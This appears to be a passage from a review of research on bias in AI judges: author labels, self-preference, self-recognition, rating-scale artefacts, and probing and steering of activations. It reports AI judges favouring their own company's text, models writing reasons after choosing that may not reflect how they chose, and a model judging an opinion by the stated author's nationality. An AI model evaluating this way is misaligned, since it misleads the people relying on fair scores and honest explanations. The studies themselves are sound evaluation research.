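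Popov concludes that Claude preferred AI labels to human ones, but his comparison group combined the "Sergey" files with the plain ones. Claude scored every named file higher than the plain file, and the three chatbot labels together gained 0.25 points, the same as "Sergey". Claude seems to have marked down the file without a name.

Nearly all these averages are statistically significant, but they cover only four documents, and four others might have given different averages.

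### Large effects on single documents

Some effects on individual texts were much larger than the averages, in which they partly cancel out. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under the "Claude" label than under the rival labels, but scored the book section 0.56 lower and the chess text 0.49 lower. Gemini scored the exam answer 0.24 higher under "Chen" than under "Sergey", but the book section 0.35 lower.

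These differences could matter to an author. On the book section, changing only the filename shifted Claude's average score by up to 0.85 points, while the highest- and lowest-scoring documents were only 1.9 points apart.

Popov estimated how much of the variation between labels was the same for every document. It was 57% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 62% for Gemini and 19% for Claude. A second study with 90 documents gave 64%, 63% and 18%. By these figures, his claim that the document-specific part is at least as big as the shared part is true only of Claude.

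The label's effect also depends on how the judge receives the text. The service Popov used removed the names of uploaded files, so he put the filename in the prompt. With this setup, the "Claude" label raised the average score Claude gave the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. In a small extra test with different software, the label made almost no difference when the text was in the prompt (5.57 against 5.58), and it lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49 when Claude opened an uploaded file. This test covered only one model and one document, but it suggests the figures may not apply to a journal's own system.

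### How a rating scale can create an apparent bias

A label can seem to affect some texts more than others simply because scores are rounded and the scale has a top and a bottom. Suppose a judge's underlying opinion of a human-written answer is 4.3 out of 5 and its opinion of an AI-written answer is 4.9. A "human" label adds 0.4 to both, and the judge has to reply with a whole number:

| Answer | Without the label | With the label | Change in the reported score |
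|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4.3, reported as 4 | 4.7, reported as 5 | +1 |
| AI-written | 4.9, reported as 5 | 5.3, reported as 5 | 0 |

The label raises the judge's underlying rating of both answers equally, but it appears to help only the answer that a person really wrote. An experimenter might mistakenly conclude that the judge checks the label against the prose.

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a paper on statistical audits of language models, shows this with simulated data. The attributes' effects on the underlying scores added up, with no interactions, meaning that no attribute changed the effect of another. A test for interactions should flag about 5% of such cases by chance. After the data were rounded and cut off at the ends of the answer scale, the rate was significantly above 5% in 19 of 20 settings. The test was working properly, because rounding had created real interactions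 in the answers that didn't exist in the underlying scores.

Popov's judges could score to one decimal place but made little use of that precision. Three scores, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.8, made up 76% of Claude's replies. If a document lies near the boundary between 3.5 and 4.5, a small upward effect from the label will raise some of its scores by a full point. The same effect may not change the scores of a document far from a boundary. Some of Claude's document-specific bias may therefore come from its habit of repeating a few scores.

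Rounding can't fully explain these results, because it can enlarge or hide a label's effect but can't reverse it. Compared with rival labels, the "Claude" label raised the exam answer's score and lowered the book section's, so it must have affected Claude's assessment of the two texts differently.

### Ninety texts written by AI

A test on human-written documents can't show whether a judge favours its own writing, so in his second study Popov had one model from each of the three companies write a text for each of the same 30 briefs. The briefs covered academic topics, general essays and reports. He also added two filenames, "v2" and "from Catherine". The same judges each scored all 90 texts 12 times under each of the eight filenames, giving 25,920 scores.

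Popov first used the scores under the plain filename, which didn't name an author, to check whether judges favoured text from their own company. Because judges may differ in strictness and writers in quality, he estimated both effects from the six pairings in which judge and writer came from different companies. He then predicted the score each judge would give its own company's text if it showed no favouritism.

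In the formula below, the first letter stands for the judge's company and the second for the writer's: O for OpenAI, A for Anthropic and G for Google. With an ordinary least-squares fit, the predicted score for OpenAI's judge on OpenAI's text is

$$\hat{y}_{OO} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,y_{OA} + (y_{GO} - y_{GA}) + y_{OG} + (y_{AO} - y_{AG})\,\right]$$

For example, suppose OpenAI's judge gives Anthropic's text 5.5, and Google's judge rates OpenAI's text 0.2 points higher than Anthropic's. We would then expect OpenAI's judge to give OpenAI's text 5.7. Suppose the same calculation with Google's text and Anthropic's judge also gives 5.7. If OpenAI's judge actually gives OpenAI's text 6.0, it has favoured that text by 0.3 points.

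The table shows the result of this comparison and of two label comparisons, all in points on the ten-point scale.

| Judge | Own company's text, plain filename | Own label against rival labels, on own company's text | AI labels against human names, on all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 | −0.13 |

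GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini favoured text from their own companies. Gemini's preference appeared in all 30 briefs and GPT-6.1 Sol's in 29, while Claude marked its own company's text down in 25. The study can't separate self-preference from family preference, because no judge scored two different models from its own company.

The text had a much larger effect than the label. GPT-6.1 Sol favoured OpenAI's writing by a third of a point, but telling it that the writing came from ChatGPT rather than a rival added only 0.02 points. All three judges scored texts lower under a chatbot's name than under a person's. This penalty was much more consistent than in the first study, and because it was measured across 30 briefs, it is less likely to depend on a few odd documents.

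Claude's apparent bias against Anthropic's text is less certain, because the prediction accounts for a judge that is stricter by a fixed amount but not for one that spreads its scores more widely. Claude had the widest range of scores in the first study. If Anthropic's texts were the weakest of the three, a judge with a wider spread would score them lower than predicted even if it had no bias against them.

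### People and models in a test of literary style

Label effects can be far larger than Popov found. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in each of those styles. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of two passages better matched a style, such as science fiction or Cockney. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels reversed.

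| Who chose | No author named | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 48% | 62% |
| Models | 49% | 30% | 64% |

The percentages show how often they chose GPT-4's passage. Reversing the labels raised its share by 14 points among people and by 34 among models. Haverals and Martin also give the difference as Cohen's h, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions:

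$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

Here p₁ is the share with reversed labels and p₂ is the share with correct labels. The result was 0.28 for people and 0.70 for models, and the effect was larger for each of the 13 models than for people.

Careless participants would weaken the human effect, but a 34-point effect would shrink to 14 points only if about 60% of participants ignored the labels. That seems unlikely, because people decided faster when they saw labels, taking about 90 seconds instead of 116.

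The original labels named Queneau, but his being more famous than most writers didn't matter much. The effect on models was of similar size when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when they contrasted "an award-winning AI" with "a human". In a second study, 14 models judged one another's versions against Queneau's. Reversing the labels raised how often they chose the AI versions from 40% to 66%.

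The lipogram, one of the styles, shows that labels can lead judges into plain errors. A lipogram avoids a certain letter, here "e". Queneau's translator managed this, but GPT-4's version contained nine e's. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 cases when it was correctly labeled as AI-written and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often under the human label (6 of 33, compared with 12 of 31 under the AI label), so they seem to have checked for the letter.

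When the labels changed, the models' written reasons changed along with their choices. When a model discussed rule-following under both sets of labels, it switched which passage it favoured on that point about 30% of the time, compared with 9% for clarity. Clarity may have been harder to reinterpret, but the models wrote their reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not show how they chose.

Labels can affect people's judgments more than models'. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) had 505 people and three models rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. People rated comments with a logical fallacy 3.35 on average when the comments were labeled as human-written and 2.53 when they were labeled as AI-written. The label made little difference to their ratings of sound comments. Ratings by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ reliably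 between any two labels.

The models in that study were newer than many of those in the Queneau test, and they were asked a more specific question. They also rated one comment at a time. In the Queneau test, the judge saw two passages side by side with opposite labels, which may have made the comparison seem to be about authorship.

### Stated sources and political opinions

Germani and Spitale (2025) ran a much larger study, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. Four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, such as vaccine policy and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement, once with no source given and once under each of nine stated sources, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

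Three of the models agreed slightly less when the stated author was a language model than when there was no stated source. The drop was between 0.34% and 0.85%, and even the label "a person" lowered their agreement a little. For o3-mini, both labels raised agreement by about the same amount. In the university's announcement, UZH News' *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, Spitale calls the result "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content", which is a strong description of a drop of less than 1%.

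The rating scale could have hidden larger effects. Average agreement without a source was above 90% and often around 95%, so a label could lower it a lot but raise it by only a few points.

Stating the author's nationality had a much larger effect than stating that the author was an AI. Deepseek's agreement fell by 6.18% overall when the stated author was "a person from China". Its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was from China. Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. It appears to have rated how well the opinion suited the speaker, so a label can change what a judge rates as well as the rating it gives.

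### Labels that say "this is yours"

Popov found that giving a text the judge's own label had almost no benefit except with Gemini, but a filename containing "ChatGPT" is an indirect way to tell GPT-6.1 Sol that it wrote something. Chae and colleagues used more direct labels in the experiment where models selected story ingredients from ready-made sentences. They paired selections that a judge had scored about equally without labels, then called each one either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model".

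All ten judges gave text higher scores when it was labeled as their own, by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The difference was the same whether or not the label was true. In a repeat with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12.

This is the best evidence that an explicit claim of authorship can cause self-preference. It doesn't show a preference for AI authors in general, because eight of the ten judges scored selections lower when they were labeled as the work of "another language model" than when they had no label.

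The result also doesn't hold in every setting. In the Zurich study, three of the four models agreed less with statements when told they had written them. A model may be more careful when rating political opinions attributed to it than when rating creative work.

Labels with real model names add a further complication because the models have reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge one another's blog posts. Claude's posts received 60% of preferences under their true name and 18% when labelled "Gemini". The other judges also favoured the "Claude" label, so Claude may have favoured it because of Claude's reputation rather than because the name was its own.

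### Favouring the prose and marking down the label

If judges favoured AI text because they thought an AI wrote it, labelling a text as AI-written should raise its score. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, tested this most directly by varying the real author and the stated author separately. They took 150 health questions with answers by human professionals and had GPT-4o write answers of similar length and format. Eight models and 40 people saw answers with true or false author labels and rated how much they trusted them on a five-point scale.

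All eight models trusted the same answer more when the label said a human had written it, and most of these differences were statistically significant. Yet all eight also gave higher ratings to the answers that GPT-4o had really written. The judges therefore favoured AI prose and marked down the AI label in the same experiment. People did the same:

| Real author | Label "human" | Label "AI" |
|---|---|---|
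| Human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

These are the people's average ratings. GPT-4o's answers may have been better, so this isn't evidence of a bias towards AI prose. It does show that something in the text attracted the judges, since the label had the opposite effect. Popov found the same pattern in GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini. Each preferred its own company's text but rated text lower when it was labelled as AI-written.

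This counts against explicit bias toward AI authors as the main cause of AI-for-AI preference, but it doesn't rule such a bias out. A label's effect combines everything the label triggers, so a judge with a slight bias toward AI authors and a stronger learned bias against the words "AI-generated" would still give text with that label a lower score. Haverals and Martin, like Sun and colleagues, suggest that models may have learned the bias against the label from people, through the text and human ratings used in training.

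Changing the label also tests only how a judge responds to stated authorship. In most experiments on AI-for-AI preference, the judge wasn't told who wrote the text, but it might still recognise AI prose, or its own, and respond to that.

Most real texts carry no label either. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites an estimate that, in early 2025, about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. A judge that favors AI-written prose but penalizes disclosed AI use would give the 40 undisclosed papers the full advantage and the one that disclosed only part of it.

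## Self-recognition and what happens inside the judge

A judge might recognise its own text even without a label, and favour it for that reason. Panickssery and colleagues proposed this self-recognition hypothesis in their 2024 study of news summaries. They use "recognition" to mean only the ability to tell one's own text from other text, and don't claim that a model has any notion of itself.

### Recognition and preference in news summaries

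The team used 1,000 articles each from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two news datasets that include human-written summaries. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 which of two summaries was better, and in a separate prompt asked each model which one it had written.

GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 had trouble distinguishing its summaries from GPT-4's, and Llama 2 could distinguish its own only from human-written ones. When the models were shown a single summary and asked whether they had written it, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and it answered no for almost every summary, including its own.

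To test whether recognition causes preference, "LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using pairs of summaries from 500 articles. Both models reached over 90% accuracy, and the skill carried over from one dataset to the other. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

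Training can have side effects, so the team also trained the models on unrelated tasks: picking the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels, always answering "1", and answering at random. These models fell on the same line, which the team took as a sign that side effects don't explain the link.

The models could lie on one line even if recognition had no effect on preference. The prompts were nearly identical apart from the question, so a model trained to pick the longer summary may pick it whatever the question is. Its recognition and preference scores would then be equal, because both would be the share of pairs in which its own summary is longer. A model that always answers "1" gets 50% on both. A model trained to identify its own summary may also keep picking it when the question is about quality.

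Before training, Llama 2 could hardly recognise its own summaries on XSUM, yet its confidence that it had written a summary correlated at 0.73 with its confidence that the summary was better. This also suggests that something other than authorship links the two answers. One impression of the text, such as how polished it seemed, could have produced both.

Panickssery and colleagues also considered the reverse possibility, that models recognise their text because it is better. They found no general preference for summaries by the newly trained models over those by the original models (0.46 on average, where 0.5 is neutral). Better writing therefore doesn't explain why recognition improved with training, but it could still explain why the models recognised their text before training.

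They concluded that they had evidence for the hypothesis, but that fully validating it would take tools for looking inside the model. Their news summaries are now weak evidence for it, because under the matched controls in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior ones.

### How well models recognise their own text

Later studies disagree about whether models can recognize their own writing at all. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to find their own answer just chose the one they considered best. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models asked whether they had written a text scored below 90%, which a model could get by always answering "no", since there were ten possible authors. When asked which of the ten had written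 a text, they did about as well as chance.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers ask the question. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models did better when they compared two texts than when they saw only one, and results varied a lot between types of text.

Models also tended to claim whatever text they thought was good. Their accuracy was close to 100% against much weaker writers but fell below 50% against stronger ones, meaning they claimed the stronger model's text more often than their own. Their scores on "which is yours?" and "which is better?" were closely related, sharing 61% to 89% of their variation, depending on the type of text.

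Some recognition seems to remain after allowing for this. The team estimated how well each model would recognize its own text when the other writer had the same Chatbot Arena rating. For pairs of texts in an ordinary prompt, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above 50%, and for 17 the margin of error excluded chance. But equal ratings don't guarantee equally good answers to a particular question, and a model may rate its own kind of answer more highly than Arena voters do.

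St. Amand and colleagues then repeated the training experiment with three newer models. After training to recognise their own text, models called it better more often, by a median of 25 percentage points in pairs and 7 points for single texts. In pairs, the models may again have been answering the question they were trained on. But the training could also increase self-preference on AlpacaEval, where the judge ranks answers from many models. Because that task looks different from the training prompts, this is better evidence that learning to recognise one's text can change how one judges it. It doesn't show that untrained judges favour themselves for this reason.

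A model can also react to its own text without being asked who wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models predict more confidently after reading their own text than after reading another model's, even when both models wrote as pirates. This could be the familiarity that perplexity measures, without the model separately identifying the author.

### Reading and changing activations

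When a model reads a prompt, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, each list has 4,096 numbers, so one can think of it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Researchers look for directions in this space that correspond to some property, such as "written by a model".

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each number and adds up the weighted numbers. If a probe can tell human text from AI text, the activations contain information that separates the two. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may have learned something trivial. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined an internal feature that separated ChatGPT's text from human text fairly well. The feature mostly responded to punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset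 tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

To find out whether a direction matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, the two simplest changes are

$$\text{steering: } h' = h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad \text{removal: } h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Steering pushes the activations along the direction by an amount α. If this changes the verdict, the direction can influence verdicts, although a strong push can create a state that never occurs in normal use. Removal deletes the activations' component along the direction. If the preference then shrinks, the model was probably relying on that direction.

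A third method, activation patching, copies activations from one text into the model as it processes another, so the inserted values at least come from a real text. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) uses patching to test whether a few internal units are enough to make a detector classify a text as AI-written. It also replaces those units' activations with average values to test whether the units are necessary.

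### A direction for "I wrote this"

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, applied steering and removal to recognition. (This is Nina Panickssery; Arjun Panickssery led the study of news summaries.) They first tested Llama 3 8B by showing it one text at a time. The chat version distinguished its own writing from human writing with 52% to 66% accuracy on four datasets, while the base version, without chat training, scored about 50%.

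With all texts trimmed to the same length, the chat model could still distinguish its own text from human text, but mostly not from other chatbots' text. It may therefore have been recognising AI prose in general.

On one dataset, the model's own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs, so perplexity would have been an excellent clue to which text was its own. Yet the model's answers hardly correlated with perplexity (0.16 at most), and in most cases it would have done better by relying on perplexity alone. At least in this model, whether it identifies a text as its own seems to be separate from how predictable the text is to it.

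To find the direction, the researchers took 290 pairs of texts that the model had classified correctly and subtracted its average activations for the human texts from those for its own. At the best settings, adding this direction in the middle layers made the model label every text as its own, and subtracting it made the model label none as its own. Removing the direction reduced the share of texts it labeled as its own from about 50% to under 30%.

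That drop occurred for human texts as well as the model's own, so it shows that the model uses the direction to attribute texts to itself, but not that it uses the direction to tell the texts apart. A better test of the latter is to remove the direction from the text while leaving the answer position alone. The model then became less sure of the correct answer in only 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect.

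Cheerful, conversational texts activated the direction most strongly, while unpleasant or very technical texts had the opposite effect, so the direction may partly represent "sounds like a chatbot". Ackerman and Panickssery also added the direction to only the words of one text in the prompt, and the model became more likely to pick that text as its own. They didn't test whether the model also rated the text as better, so the experiment doesn't connect recognition to preference.

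### Steering a judge away from its own summaries

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to steer preference itself. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own summaries of XSUM articles with GPT-3.5's, and three models from other developers decided by majority which summary was better. Llama's verdicts fell into three groups: choosing its own summary when it was worse (harmful self-preference), choosing its own when it was better (deserved self-preference), and correctly choosing GPT-3.5's.

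The team built one kind of steering direction by subtracting the average activations for biased verdicts from those for unbiased ones. They found another by optimisation, adjusting a direction step by step until it reversed biased verdicts. They built each kind twice, once from prompts that identified the judge's own summary and once from prompts that didn't. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed. An ideal method would change all of the first group and none of the others.

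| Method | Harmful self-preference | Deserved self-preference | Correct choice of GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages, authors named | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Averages, authors hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Optimised, authors named | 23 | 78 | 83 |
| Optimised, authors hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Further training on preferred summaries | 49 | 11 | 8 |

The 97% is less impressive alongside the other scores in its row. A direction that made the judge choose GPT-3.5's summary every time would score 100, 100 and 0, and both directions built from averages come close to that. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions, or that no linear direction may capture it. The simpler reading is that the directions they found push the judge towards the rival's summary regardless of quality. Ordinary further training corrected only half of the harmful cases but left most of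 the sound verdicts unchanged.

The "harmful" label is also doubtful. When people checked the majority verdicts, they agreed with 80.2% of them overall but with only 43.8% in the harmful group. In more than half of the harmful cases, people sided with Llama's choice of its own summary. If steering reversed these cases as often as the other harmful ones, most of its "corrections" moved the judge away from human opinion.

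### Surface cues inside the judge

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, July 2026, a different team from the one that studied résumés) avoids much of this trouble by keeping the content of each answer fixed. The team took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, had six models answer them, and made versions of each answer with seven kinds of surface cue. Some versions had a note attached, such as a claim that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful or that its author was an extremist. Others had a slightly different length or tone, or added citations. Human raters checked six of the seven cues and found the altered answers about as good as the originals.

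Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. Negative cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3 14B), while positive cues had little effect. Llama 3.1 8B gave the plain answers 5.84 on average and answers with bad reviews 4.28. Good reviews also lowered its score, to 5.38. A note that the answer had been "carefully revised", the only positive cue that clearly helped, raised the score to 6.61.

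Xu and colleagues then examined the activations of three open judges at the last token before the score. Activations for answers with cues were shifted from those for plain answers, in directions that varied by cue. For each cue they studied, five directions accounted for at least 83% of the shift.

The team next added the main direction for a cue to Llama 3.1 8B's activations for plain answers. For comparison, they also added the directions of other cues and random directions, all of the same strength. The table shows how many points the scores moved.

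| Cue | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reviews | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Disliked author | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Missing citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| "Not reviewed by any human" | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Pushing the model in random directions had little effect on the scores, so disturbance alone doesn't explain why they moved. The directions for the other cues had an intermediate effect, which suggests that the cues affect the score partly through the same mechanism.

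Subtracting a direction also worked. For three negative cues, it removed 52% to 62% of the change in scores, compared with 9% to 15% when a language model rewrote the answer to neutralise the cue. On answers that the team hadn't used to find the direction, it removed 45% to 54%. The two experiments are good evidence that these directions can control the score. Xu and colleagues add that the judge may normally reach its biased scores in other ways as well.

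It is less clear whether the judge remained accurate. The team required a valid score in at least 93% of cases and checked whether the steered judge ranked answers in roughly the same order as it had ranked the plain ones. After the correction for bad reviews, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.67. When the team required at least 0.85, the reduction in bias fell to between 38% and 45%. But even a judge that keeps its original ranking may be inaccurate, because that ranking may have put wrong answers above right ones. The benchmarks have answer keys, so one could test directly whether steering changes how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones.

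The correction also covered only answers that had lost at least two points because of a cue. In real use, a judge would have to apply it without knowing which answers those are.

### The missing experiment on AI and human text

None of these studies explains why judges prefer AI text to human text. Xu and colleagues studied surface cues, Barzdukas and colleagues compared two models' summaries, and Ackerman and Panickssery studied claims of authorship. No study appears to have traced a preference for AI over human text to the judge's internal features.

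*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) found that a simple probe can separate human from AI text, and that the probe's score also reflects how heavily a model has edited a text. The paper did not establish that a single direction works for all AI text.

A model may clearly distinguish human from AI text internally without this affecting its verdict. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six open models, each before and after chat training, on German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Probes separated the human and AI texts well. But the models did poorly when asked who had written a text, often rating the human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. Chat training made their answers worse on average. In a pilot test with commercial models, GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own chat messages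 AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

Laubrock also trained a model on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. Its answers improved on the newspaper and textbook material but became inverted on the chat messages. A little training can evidently change how a model's answers relate to what it represents internally, so a researcher who finds an "AI text" direction in a judge can't assume that this direction raises the judge's scores.

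Researchers could remove that direction while a judge compares, for example, human and AI product descriptions, and see whether its preference shrinks. When search researchers did something similar with retrievers, about half of the preference remained. As with the retrievers, a drop would be hard to interpret, because the direction may also capture how clear the sentences are. The experiment would therefore also need pairs in which the AI text is known to be better, to check that the judge still chooses it.
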